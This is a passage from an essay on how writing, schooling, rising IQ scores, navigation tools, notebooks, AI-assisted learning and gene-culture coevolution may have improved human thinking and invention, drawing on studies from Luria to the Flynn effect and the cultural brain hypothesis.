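The results also don't settle whether writing helped people invent formal logic. It may have, even if anyone can now learn logic from a teacher without reading. Scribner and Cole themselves warn that people may no longer need writing to learn something they couldn't have invented without it.

The Vai also kept most of their texts private, so readers seldom learned anything new from them. Hipparchus, by contrast, could build on Timocharis's work because he had access to it. A script used only for private letters and accounts is useful, but it does little to help strangers or later generations make further discoveries. To speed up the invention of cognitive tools, a society needs ways to circulate texts as well as people who can read them.

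### How shallow the change is

Learning to read changes how the brain responds to speech as well as to print, even in adults. But Yudkowsky was talking about the brain's rules for learning when he called writing's effect on the brain "comparatively shallow", and the evidence so far suggests that these rules stay the same. The neuronal recycling hypothesis assumes that learners adapt existing circuits within limits that the brain already imposes. Some of the changes in the Indian villagers were deep inside the brain, but this doesn't show that the rules changed, because ordinary learning can change connections there too.

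Education also doesn't seem to add neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* (2024) describes a comparison that found similar numbers of hippocampal neurons in men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight. Education might still change how people learn in other ways. But the Vai results don't indicate that literacy improves learning in general, and the Portuguese findings on invented words suggest at most an improvement in one kind of learning.

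Writing probably contributed much more to later discoveries by storing information than by changing readers' brains. Hipparchus needed Timocharis's measurement, but an assistant could have read it to him. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the brain and still be wrong that writing did little to improve the improver.

The benefits still built up slowly. About 2,400 years passed between the first Mesopotamian writing and the Greek alphabet, and in 1820 only about one adult in eight could read. Reading is also slow. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for English, someone who read for eight hours every day for 60 years would get through about 2.5 billion words. That is roughly 30,000 books, a tiny fraction of what a large library holds.

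## Schooling and the rise in intelligence test scores

Among the Vai, people who had been to school did better on general tests of sorting and reasoning, but people who had learned only the local script did not. Schooling may improve thinking in general, or it may teach the particular skills needed for such tests. A general improvement would matter more for later inventions, because inventors work on problems that nobody has taught them to solve.

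### Luria's interviews

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. The government was opening schools there and forcing peasants onto collective farms, so he could compare illiterate peasants with neighbours who had recently had some schooling.

In one task, Alexander Luria showed people a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which one didn't belong. Illiterate peasants typically refused to remove the log, because the tools would be useless without it. Of 26 such peasants, 21 grouped objects by how people use them together, and only one relied entirely on categories such as "tools". All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling used categories.

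Luria also gave people syllogisms. One stated that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Illiterate peasants usually said that they didn't know, that they had only seen black or brown bears, or that Luria should ask someone who had been there. They did better when the premises concerned familiar things such as growing cotton. The schooled participants answered that the bears were white.

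Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people reason. But the peasants' answers contain plenty of logic. One man sensibly argued from the evidence he had, saying that he might believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but had never seen one himself and so couldn't say. The psychologist Sylvia Scribner found similar answers in Liberia, but when villagers there reasoned from the given premises, they almost always reached the right conclusion. In 2005 Maria Dias and her colleagues reported that Brazilian adults with little or no schooling reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the story was set on a distant planet, where their own experience obviously didn't apply.

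The peasants also had good reasons to be wary of educated strangers from Moscow during collectivisation. Luria's schooled participants were mostly younger than the peasants and differed from them in other ways. His interviews are therefore weak evidence that unschooled people can't reason abstractly, but better evidence that school teaches people to accept a premise for the sake of argument, a habit that is useful in mathematics.

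### What a year of school adds

People who stay at school longer get higher IQ scores, partly because children with high scores stay at school longer. To separate this from the effect of schooling itself, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, all from studies with one of three designs.

| Design | Who is compared | Participants | IQ points per extra year |
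|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| Policy change | People affected and unaffected by a longer period of compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| School-entry date | Children born on either side of the cutoff for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

The average across all the estimates was 3.4 points, but the designs measure different things. The 5.2-point estimate comes from tests of children, and nobody had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

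The earlier-test design has a different problem, which is that the earlier score measures ability imperfectly. Two people can get the same score at age 11 even though one is abler and had a bad day, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the estimates for higher education shrink after a correction for this unreliability.

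Policy changes provide the best evidence, because pupils don't choose when a law takes effect. In the 1950s and 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different places. Researchers used these differences in timing to estimate that each extra year added 3.7 points to young men's scores at about age 19. In policy studies, the effect showed no sign of fading by about age 70. But these studies mainly measure the effect on people who would otherwise have left school early, so we can't assume that a fifth year of university does as much.

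These studies mostly measured scores on individual tests, so they don't show whether general ability rose. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, called g, which is a statistical quantity and not a known part of the brain. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data from 1,091 Scots who took a range of tests at about age 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. In the model that best fitted the data, education directly improved scores on seven of the ten later tests without raising g.

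The three tests with no link to education involved holding numbers, letters or positions in mind. Similarly, three years of training in the mental abacus trial improved arithmetic but not working memory. An earlier analysis of the same Scots also found no link between education and reaction time. But the participants weren't assigned to different amounts of schooling, and the models in which education raised g also fitted the data well. Even if education doesn't raise g, improving scores on seven tests is a broad effect.

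### A century of rising scores

IQ tests are scored against a sample of the population, whose average score is set at 100. When publishers update a test, they usually find that new test-takers score above 100 on average on the old version. This rise across generations is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale scores, which average several kinds of test, rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 29 points over the period. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge, rose by 0.41 points a year, while scores on crystallised tests, which measure knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 0.21. The gains were fastest between the world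 wars and slowed after the 1980s, when crystallised scores almost stopped rising.

If we take these figures literally, an average person from 1909 would score about 71 today, just above the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Since most people in 1909 managed jobs and families well, the scores can't mean the same thing in both periods.

Schooling probably explains part of the rise, but not all of it. If average schooling rose by six years over the century and each year added two points, schooling would account for 12 of the 29 points. It could account for fewer, because nobody has established that the effects of successive years add up. Scores have also risen among children too young for school. And they rose faster on tests that require little knowledge, which is odd if schools mainly teach knowledge. Researchers have suggested many other causes, including better nutrition, less disease,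 smaller families and more practice at taking tests.

### The reversal in Norway

Scores have since fallen in several countries. The evidence from Norway is unusually good because its army tested nearly every young man. The magazine Reason reported that the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

Some researchers had worried that scores were falling because less intelligent parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. A younger brother doesn't on average inherit worse genes than an older one, so if genes caused the decline, it should disappear when brothers are compared. Instead, Bratsberg and Rogeberg could reproduce the whole rise and fall from differences between brothers, after allowing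 for birth order.

A later summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), explains that the true decline was probably larger than the raw figures suggest. More men were missing scores towards the end of the period, and men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers. The comparison doesn't identify what in the environment changed.

Recent results elsewhere are mixed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. But *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports gains on all 12 tests taken by Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2007. Three of the tests continued until 2016, and scores on one of them, verbal analogies, fell over the period as a whole. The sample was only 204 people who had all passed a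 demanding selection process, so it is weak evidence about Austrians in general. On current evidence, some abilities are still rising in some places, but there is no longer a single worldwide trend.

Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed that people become better at mental tasks partly because those around them do, so a small improvement in schooling or nutrition could raise scores by more than its direct effect. If the gain k of this feedback loop had been 1 or more, scores would have kept rising without any further help. Instead, the rise slowed, so k was probably below 1, unless some harmful change was strong enough to offset the loop's effect.

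### When a test stops measuring the same thing

To find out whether general ability rose, psychologists check for measurement invariance. A test is invariant over time if two people with the same underlying ability, born decades apart, can expect the same score on each part of it. In the simplest case, a person's expected score on one part is

score = a + b × g,

where a reflects how easy that part is and b reflects how strongly it depends on general ability. Invariance requires a and b to stay the same for every generation. If average general ability then rises by some amount, each part should rise by b times that amount. Parts that depend on general ability to a similar degree should therefore show similar gains.

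American children's gains on the Wechsler tests between 1947 and 2002 varied widely by subtest. By Flynn's estimate, their scores rose by about 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but by only about four on vocabulary and two on arithmetic. All three subtests depend heavily on general ability (g), so an increase in g alone could not have produced such different gains. A child in 2002 evidently found Similarities easier than an equally able child did in 1947.

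In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues examined five datasets from the Netherlands, Estonia and Denmark. They found that the tests did not measure abilities in the same way across generations in any of the five. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree reached a similar conclusion about Norwegian conscripts in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (2025). The rise in scores until 1993 came mainly from figure-pattern puzzles, while the later fall came from word comprehension and arithmetic. The researchers could not attribute either trend to general intelligence (g).

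This also complicates the reversal. Rogeberg told Science Norway that he and Bratsberg had only total scores, and that other analyses showed abstract reasoning holding up well. A change in the test may also have contributed. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, note that the arithmetic section became multiple choice in the 1990s, around the time men born after 1975 were taking it. Comparing brothers can't rule out such an effect, since the younger brother may have taken a different version.

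Another possibility is that abilities have become more specialised. A decathlete who trains only for the hurdles gets better at hurdling but not at the other events, and may eventually lose points overall. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports evidence from Austria that different mental abilities are now less closely linked. The later study of pilots and controllers found no such weakening, but specialists selected for high ability may be a poor sample for detecting it.

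When invariance fails, we can't infer from a change in scores that general ability (g) changed, though it may have. People could also have improved at something valuable that isn't g.

### Flynn's abstract categories

Flynn thought people in 1900 were as intelligent as we are but mostly used their minds on practical matters. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, they might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a modern child would say that both are mammals. Flynn said people had since put on "scientific spectacles", meaning that they had come to classify things in abstract terms and take hypothetical questions seriously. He attributed the change to schooling, more demanding jobs and leisure, and cited Luria's peasants as examples of the older way of thinking.

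This explains why scores rose so much on Similarities and pattern puzzles, and so little on arithmetic. Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum found further support in 2013 when they analysed the individual puzzles in a pattern test. Later generations had improved most at seeing that different-looking objects can play the same role in a pattern.

Critics point to gains that the account doesn't explain. The psychologist Richard Lynn argued that infants' scores on developmental tests had risen about as fast as IQ scores, and infants are too young to have learned to classify animals scientifically. He favoured better nutrition as the explanation. Pietschnig and Voracek note that scores on knowledge tests in German-speaking countries rose about as much as scores on reasoning tests in English-speaking ones. They attribute the general course of the gains mainly to people maturing and having children more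 slowly as life became safer, although they didn't measure this directly.

Flynn's account probably explains much of why the gains were uneven, and health explains some of the rest. If he was right, the habit of using abstract categories is a cognitive tool. It is a learned procedure, since people can acquire it within a year or two of school, and it applies to far more problems than a new notation does. But it leaves working memory and the speed of thought roughly unchanged.

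### Whether invention followed

In 1987 Flynn argued that the rise in test scores couldn't be a rise in intelligence, because there had been no obvious surge in discovery. Young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in 30 years. If the whole distribution had shifted by that amount, the share scoring above 150 on the original scale would have risen from about 0.04 per cent to 2.3 per cent, more than a fiftyfold increase. Flynn thought this should have produced a cultural renaissance, but nobody seemed to have noticed one, and the number of Dutch patents had fallen.

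The argument works well against the claim that intelligence rose as much as the scores did, but less well against the claim that it rose modestly. Several studies have found that scores rose most among low scorers. If so, there may have been few additional people with exceptional scores, who may matter most for discovery.

The psychologist Robert Howard pointed to evidence in the other direction, including the falling age of top chess players and growing numbers of patents and scientific papers. But these trends could have other causes, since chess players gained better training, countries employed more scientists, and patent numbers depend on the law as well as inventiveness. Output per researcher would be a better measure, though it can also fall because the remaining problems are harder.

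Timing also makes the comparison harder. Someone tested at 18 may not invent anything until 40, by which time their field has new instruments and far more people. Because scores rose steadily, the rise can't be matched with a particular burst of invention, as a sudden rise could be. To isolate the effect of higher scores, researchers would need to follow similar groups whose scores rose by different amounts and compare what they later invented.

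Otto Toivanen and Lotta Väänänen came closer to this for education itself. Finland opened three new technical universities in the decades after the Second World War, which made it easier for people living nearby to get an engineering degree. Toivanen and Väänänen estimated that the universities increased Finnish inventors' US patents by about a fifth. This is good evidence that education can speed up invention, but the students learned engineering, so the increase could have happened without any rise in general ability. Schooling is also limited as a way of improving the improver, because each engineer needed well over a decade of teaching before inventing anything, and the next generation had to start again from the beginning.

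## Ship navigation and notebooks: thinking spread over people and tools

Inventors work with colleagues, instruments and written notes, so it isn't obvious where their thinking takes place. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied this problem in the 1980s by watching crews navigate US Navy ships. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the navigation team and its instruments as a single thinking system with abilities that no member has alone. This view, that some thinking is done by people and tools together, is called distributed cognition.

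### Finding a ship's position

Most of Hutchins's examples come from a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. Near land, a team of up to ten people worked out the ship's position about every three minutes. *Review Symposium* describes the team's main jobs (Keller and Bazerman, 1996).

| Crew member | Job | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship | Sight three landmarks between them and report their directions | A sight with a compass scale |
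| Recorder | Writes down the directions and repeats them aloud | The log |
| Plotter | Draws the directions as lines on the chart | A protractor with a long arm, called a hoey |
| Depth operator | Measures the depth of the water | An echo sounder |
| Navigator and assistant | Supervise the others and interpret the results | The chart and the log |

One sailor could do all of this alone far from land, where there was more time. The team was therefore needed mainly to do it quickly enough in a narrow harbour.

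The chart makes the mathematics easy. A bearing is the direction of a landmark, measured in degrees clockwise from north. Suppose a lighthouse is at the point (p, q) on a map, and its bearing from the ship is θ. The ship's position (x, y) must then satisfy

(p − x) cos θ = (q − y) sin θ.

A second landmark gives a second equation, and solving the two together gives the ship's position. The crew of the *Palau* drew lines instead of solving equations. The plotter set the hoey to the reported angle, lined it up with the lighthouse and drew a line. Every point on that line satisfies the equation, so the ship must be where two such lines cross. The third line is a check, because if the three lines form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting, someone has probably made a mistake.

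Hutchins argues that a person with such a tool has radically different abilities from the same person without it. The chart replaces trigonometry with lining up a ruler, which people already do well, but it doesn't make the plotter any better at trigonometry. It also relies on measurements that surveyors made long before.

Charts also help people make better charts, because surveyors who know exactly where they are can record rocks and coastlines more accurately. The benefit of this feedback loop is limited, because once a chart is accurate to within a few metres, further accuracy makes little difference to a large ship.

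### When the gyrocompass failed

On one voyage, the *Palau* lost steam power while entering San Diego harbour, and its gyrocompass failed. Until then the bearing takers had read directions relative to true north straight from their instruments. Now they could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, so the crew had to calculate each bearing:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + angle from the bow.

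Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. With a compass heading of 327°, a deviation of 3°, a variation of 14° and a landmark 52° from the bow, the sum is 396°. Subtracting a full circle of 360° gives the landmark's true bearing, 36°.

Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions. But if the ship hasn't turned, the first three terms are the same each time. A crew that adds them once and reuses the total needs only five additions.

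*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the crew of the *Palau* arrived at an efficient procedure without anyone planning it. They divided up the additions in one way after another, each person adjusting to what the others were doing, and settled on a stable arrangement only after plotting a few dozen lines. Like the violin makers, they improved a design that none of them fully understood, but in hours rather than centuries.

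The navigation team could adapt partly because its members' knowledge overlapped. Novices start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, so senior members have usually done the junior jobs. Hutchins and his colleague Colleen Seifert found that navigation teams made many errors but caught nearly all of them.

Adding people or communication doesn't always help. When Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks, groups that communicated more sometimes reached worse conclusions, because the networks could push one another toward the same early mistake. A group can therefore improve how it organises itself without changing its members' abilities or its instruments.

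### Navigating without charts

Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia traditionally sail hundreds of miles to small islands without charts or instruments. They memorise the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set. During a voyage, the navigator imagines that the canoe stays still while an island off to one side, usually out of sight, slides backwards beneath these points. The island's position shows how far the canoe has travelled. If there is no island in a suitable place, the navigator can imagine one.

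Hutchins thinks Micronesian and Western navigators solve the same problem with different representations. He warns against concluding that their minds differ because their technology does, since much of what a Western navigator seems to know is in the chart. If anything, the Micronesian method requires more of the individual.

The methods differ more in how easily people can build on them. Micronesian navigators carry their knowledge in memory, so they can't mislay it as they could a chart, but each of them has to spend years learning it. A surveyor who corrects a chart improves it for strangers, who may not understand how the measurements were made.

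### Moving shapes in order to think

People also use the outside world to help them think in tasks that involve no written symbols. In the video game Tetris, players move falling shapes sideways or rotate them by quarter turns to fit them together at the bottom of the screen.

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the timing of Tetris players' key presses. A player who decides where a shape should go before rotating it should average 1.5 rotations for a shape with four orientations, because zero, one, two and three rotations are equally likely. Players averaged more than that. They sometimes began rotating within a tenth of a second, when the shape was only partly visible and they couldn't have known where to put it.

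Kirsh and Maglio call these extra moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions that make thinking easier. A player can rotate a shape on the screen in about 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to choose the key. Rotating it mentally took roughly 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, though that estimate comes from a pilot study of only three players. Players were more likely to rotate a partly hidden shape when they could not identify it from its visible part or its column.

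In the clearest example, which occurred in about 1 per cent of drops, players first moved the shape to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Intermediate players did this when the shape was on average about 19 squares above its destination, compared with 13 for their drops in general. This detour makes sense as a check, because the column is harder to judge from higher up.

The evidence is mixed on whether players use more or fewer epistemic actions as they improve. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that learners undid a growing share of their moves. Later researchers tested a much wider range of players and found that better players used fewer such actions. Experts may learn to do in their heads what they once did on the screen, as users of the mental abacus do.

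### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers use Tetris as one example to argue for the extended mind thesis, which holds that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They imagine a player whose brain implant rotates shapes as quickly as the game's rotate button does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. If the button does the same job, they argue, it would be arbitrary to exclude it just because it is outside the skull.

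Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto had the same belief before he opened the notebook, because the information in it was just as ready to guide him.

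Clark and Chalmers don't think every reference book is part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a convincing case. He nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he finds without further thought. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these tests for most people.

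Clark and Chalmers think access needs to be reliable but not perfect. Someone might steal Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the dark. Similarly, Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and an injury could destroy it.

### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a thinking system doesn't make something part of it. The kidneys can filter blood only because the heart pumps it to them, but the heart doesn't do any filtering. Otto's notebook could similarly be essential to his thinking without doing any of it.

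Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them, while the notebook's ink marks mean something only because people agree on how to read them. They add that human memory has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list than of those in the middle. A science that covered both might therefore have few general laws to discover.

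Clark replied that coupling was supposed to make a notebook part of a system that thinks, not something that thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't think by itself either. He also denied that every part of a mind must have meaning of its own. Finally, he argued that we would still say Martians remembered things even if their memories lacked the habits of human memory.

Other supporters of the thesis put less weight on the similarity between Otto and Inga. *Enacting Media* explains their argument that outside aids are valuable because they complement the brain, doing things it can't do well. A chart is useful because it doesn't behave like memory. This answers the complaint that notebooks and brains differ, but it gives up the simplest reason for counting the notebook as part of the mind, which is its similarity to memory.

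Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone doesn't prove a tool is part of the mind, but Clark and Chalmers also relied on what the notebook does for Otto. The remaining dispute is about how closely something must resemble human memory to count as memory, and I doubt any experiment could settle it.

### Whether growth depends on the boundary

This boundary seems important for deciding whether people have improved the improver, because a better chart improves the thinker only if the thinker includes people's tools, as Tyler held it does.

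However, the choice doesn't change any prediction about growth. Suppose people have brains of fixed ability B and tools of quality T, and improve the tools at the rate

dT/dt = cBTᵃ,

where c is a constant and a reflects how much existing tools help people make better ones. Someone who thinks that only the brain is the thinker can stop there. Someone who includes the tools might write the thinker's ability as M = BT. Because B is constant, the same equation becomes

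dM/dt = cB²⁻ᵃMᵃ.

The exponent is still *a*, and it determines whether percentage growth rises or falls. We can learn its value only from evidence about how tools affect the making of other tools.

Being part of a mind is also neither necessary nor sufficient for improving the improver. Otto's notebook may be part of his mind, but it doesn't help anyone make better notebooks. Machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes, though hardly anyone would call a lathe part of a machinist's mind.

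The parts of the process that stay the same matter more. If a quarter of the time needed to invent something goes on thinking that no tool can speed up, even perfect tools could make invention only four times as fast. This bottleneck is the version of Yudkowsky's protected level that matters for growth, and it remains even if we call the brain one component of a larger thinker.

The boundary does affect what researchers measure. In most intelligence and memory tests, people work without their notes, instruments and colleagues. Such tests are good for finding out what a tool has done to the brain, but they would miss nearly everything a chart adds to navigation.

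### What people lose by relying on aids

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and her colleagues had people type trivia into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save what they typed remembered less of it than those who expected it to be erased. But offloading can help people learn new material. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people remembered a new list of words better if they had saved the previous list. The benefit disappeared when the computer didn't save files reliably.

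Offloading may also weaken underlying skills. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had used satellite navigation more were worse at finding their way without it. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation most since the first test. This evidence is only suggestive, because so few people were retested and drivers were not randomly assigned to use satellite navigation.

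The evidence is stronger for students who use generative AI. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students who could ask an ordinary chatbot for help solved 48 per cent more mathematics practice problems than a control group, but scored 17 per cent lower than that group on a later exam without the chatbot. A chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the outcome depends on which part of the work students hand over.

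*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes another randomised study, in which students wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The essays were about equally good, but the ChatGPT users did much less to plan and check their own work. In other studies it reviews, people who used AI to compare alternatives and get repeated feedback showed small to medium gains in complex thinking.

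Experienced professionals may be affected too. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22 per cent of those done without the aid afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the decline.

Clark is more optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that combine the brain with outside resources. Some evidence suggests that people can learn from a superior machine instead of just deferring to it. Minkyu Shin and his colleagues analysed decades of professional Go games and found that players made better and more original moves after computers surpassed them. But professional players study the machine's moves and then have to compete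 without it, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for an answer never have to produce one unaided.

Generative AI also fits the Otto example only partly. It is easy to consult, but a new answer isn't something the user has previously accepted, and trusting it automatically would often be a mistake. Clark expects more personalised systems to count as parts of people's minds, according to an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes. Clark also told New Scientist that offloading can lead to more offloading, and he worries about what will happen if online services become unavailable.

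A tool that fails unnoticed can be worse than an unavailable one. In 1995 the satellite receiver on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its signal soon after the ship left Bermuda, and began to estimate the position from speed and heading. The crew kept plotting its output for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where they thought they were. *On Your Watch* warns against simply asking how they could have failed to cross-check, because the equipment had given them little reason for doubt. On the *Palau*, by contrast, a bad bearing showed up as a large triangle on the chart.

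Losing an unaided skill needn't slow the invention of new tools, because people can put the effort they save into harder problems. The loss is more serious when practising the skill is part of how people become experts. Navigators on the *Palau* learned to recognise a bad bearing by first taking bearings themselves, and simple jobs like this are often the easiest to automate.

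## Genetic change driven by culture

Over many generations, culture can alter human biology by affecting who survives and how many children they have. In gene-culture coevolution, cultural practices change which genes natural selection favours, and the changed genes in turn affect culture. Learning, by contrast, changes people's brains without changing the genes they pass on. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose some of their sense of direction, but their children don't inherit the loss. If gene-culture coevolution has changed the brain's inherited design, the brain was not fully a protected level.

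### Milk and the lactase gene

The best-understood example is the ability of some adults to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. All healthy babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, but most people make much less of it after early childhood. If they then drink milk, bacteria in the colon ferment the undigested lactose, which often causes pain, bloating and diarrhoea. About a third of people keep making lactase all their lives, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. In Europe, the trait mostly comes from a change to one letter of DNA near the lactase gene, and one copy of the change is enough to produce it.

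That variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers in central Europe (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009, *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*). Today, between 71 and 80 per cent of people in Germany and Austria carry it (*Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*). It would have been of little use without fresh milk, so its spread depended on people keeping dairy animals. Arab and African populations have other variants with the same effect. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, report strong selection for such variants in several populations of Eurasia and Africa. This is unlikely to have happened repeatedly by chance.

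Researchers are less sure why the trait was so useful. In 2022 Richard Evershed and his colleagues used about 7,000 fat residues from ancient pottery to estimate how much milk Europeans had used over the past 9,000 years. Milk use explained the variant's spread no better than constant selection did, even though the variant would be expected to spread fastest where people used the most milk. Among half a million living Britons, people with the variant drank only slightly more milk than others and weren't consistently healthier. Evershed and his colleagues suggested that the diarrhoea milk can cause in people without the variant, a nuisance when they are well fed, could kill them during a famine or an epidemic. Signs of population crashes and crowded settlements explained the variant's spread better, though these are only indirect measures of hunger and disease.

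Dairy farming doesn't always lead to genetic change. *Precision nutrition across climates* points out that Central Asian herders consume a lot of dairy but mostly lack lactase persistence. Gut bacteria may help some people tolerate milk, and fermenting it into yoghurt or cheese reduces the lactose. Populations can therefore adapt to the same cultural practice through genetic change in one place and through another cultural practice elsewhere.

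### Cooking and the brain

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking changed human bodies much more than milk did. Cooking softens food and lets the body extract more energy from it. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Wrangham thinks our ancestors began to cook nearly two million years ago, and that this allowed *Homo erectus* to evolve smaller teeth, a smaller gut and a larger brain.

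There is good evidence that cooked food provides more usable energy. In experiments that Wrangham and his colleagues published in 2011, mice maintained their weight better on cooked meat or sweet potato than on the same food raw. Many women on strict raw-food diets have irregular periods or none, which suggests that modern humans have adapted to cooked or heavily processed food.

The evidence that cooking made brains larger is much weaker. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a cave used by humans, from South Africa, are about a million years old, and signs of regular fire use become common only from about 400,000 years ago. Brains had begun to grow long before either date. Traces of early fires rarely survive, so Wrangham could still be right about the timing, but people could also have made food easier to eat by slicing and pounding it. And extra energy only makes a large brain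 possible, without explaining why having one was an advantage.

### The cultural brain hypothesis

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, propose that brains grew because larger brains let animals store and use more knowledge. They assume that larger brains have biological drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps animals survive or have more offspring. An animal can acquire this knowledge by itself or from others.

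These assumptions can produce a feedback loop. As knowledge accumulates in a group, individuals with larger brains benefit because they can learn more of it. Their descendants can then accumulate still more knowledge, which favours even larger brains. But if a group knows little, a larger brain is a disadvantage to animals that learn mainly by copying.

Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested this in a simulation that began with 50 groups of ten individuals. These individuals had tiny brains and no knowledge, and learned only by themselves. Each new individual inherited its brain size and its tendency to learn from others, with occasional mutations. Individuals learned from a parent or by themselves, and could later learn from other adults. Some moved to another group. Then they died or reproduced. Groups with more knowledge could support more members. Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations,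 or five to six million years, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

In the simulation, the chance of dying before reproducing is

d = (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b),

where b is brain size, a is the amount of knowledge, which can't exceed b, and λ is how well knowledge protects against death. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If λ is 2 and the brain is full, the chance falls to 3.4 per cent.

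Most simulated species continued to learn mainly alone. Brains and culture took off together only under a narrow range of conditions:

- **Copying.** Learners had to retain nearly everything they copied. The threshold fell to about 85 per cent when social learning was already common at the start.
- **Discovery.** Individuals had to be good enough at learning alone to discover things worth copying, but not so good that they had no reason to copy.
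- **Payoff.** Knowledge had to improve survival enough to cover the cost of a larger brain.
- **Reproduction.** Having more knowledge could bring only slightly more offspring. When the best-informed individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew at first, but the population lost the variation it needed for social learning to spread and often died out.

The copying condition is probably too strict, because Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately put social learners at a disadvantage. They also kept the accuracy of copying fixed within each simulation, whereas in reality it can evolve and, if Heyes is right, improve without any genetic change.

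They checked the model by comparing real primates with the simulated species that relied mainly on social learning. A correlation of 1 means two traits rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Traits compared | Simulated social learners | Real primates |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of the juvenile period | 0.17 | 0.61 |
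| Group size and length of the juvenile period | 0.22 | 0.57 |

All the correlations are positive, as the hypothesis predicts, but those involving the juvenile period are much weaker in the simulation than in real primates. This may be partly because the simulation represents a long childhood only as a chance of a second round of learning. The correlation between brain size and social learning in real primates also drops to 0.36 after correcting for the similarity between closely related species.

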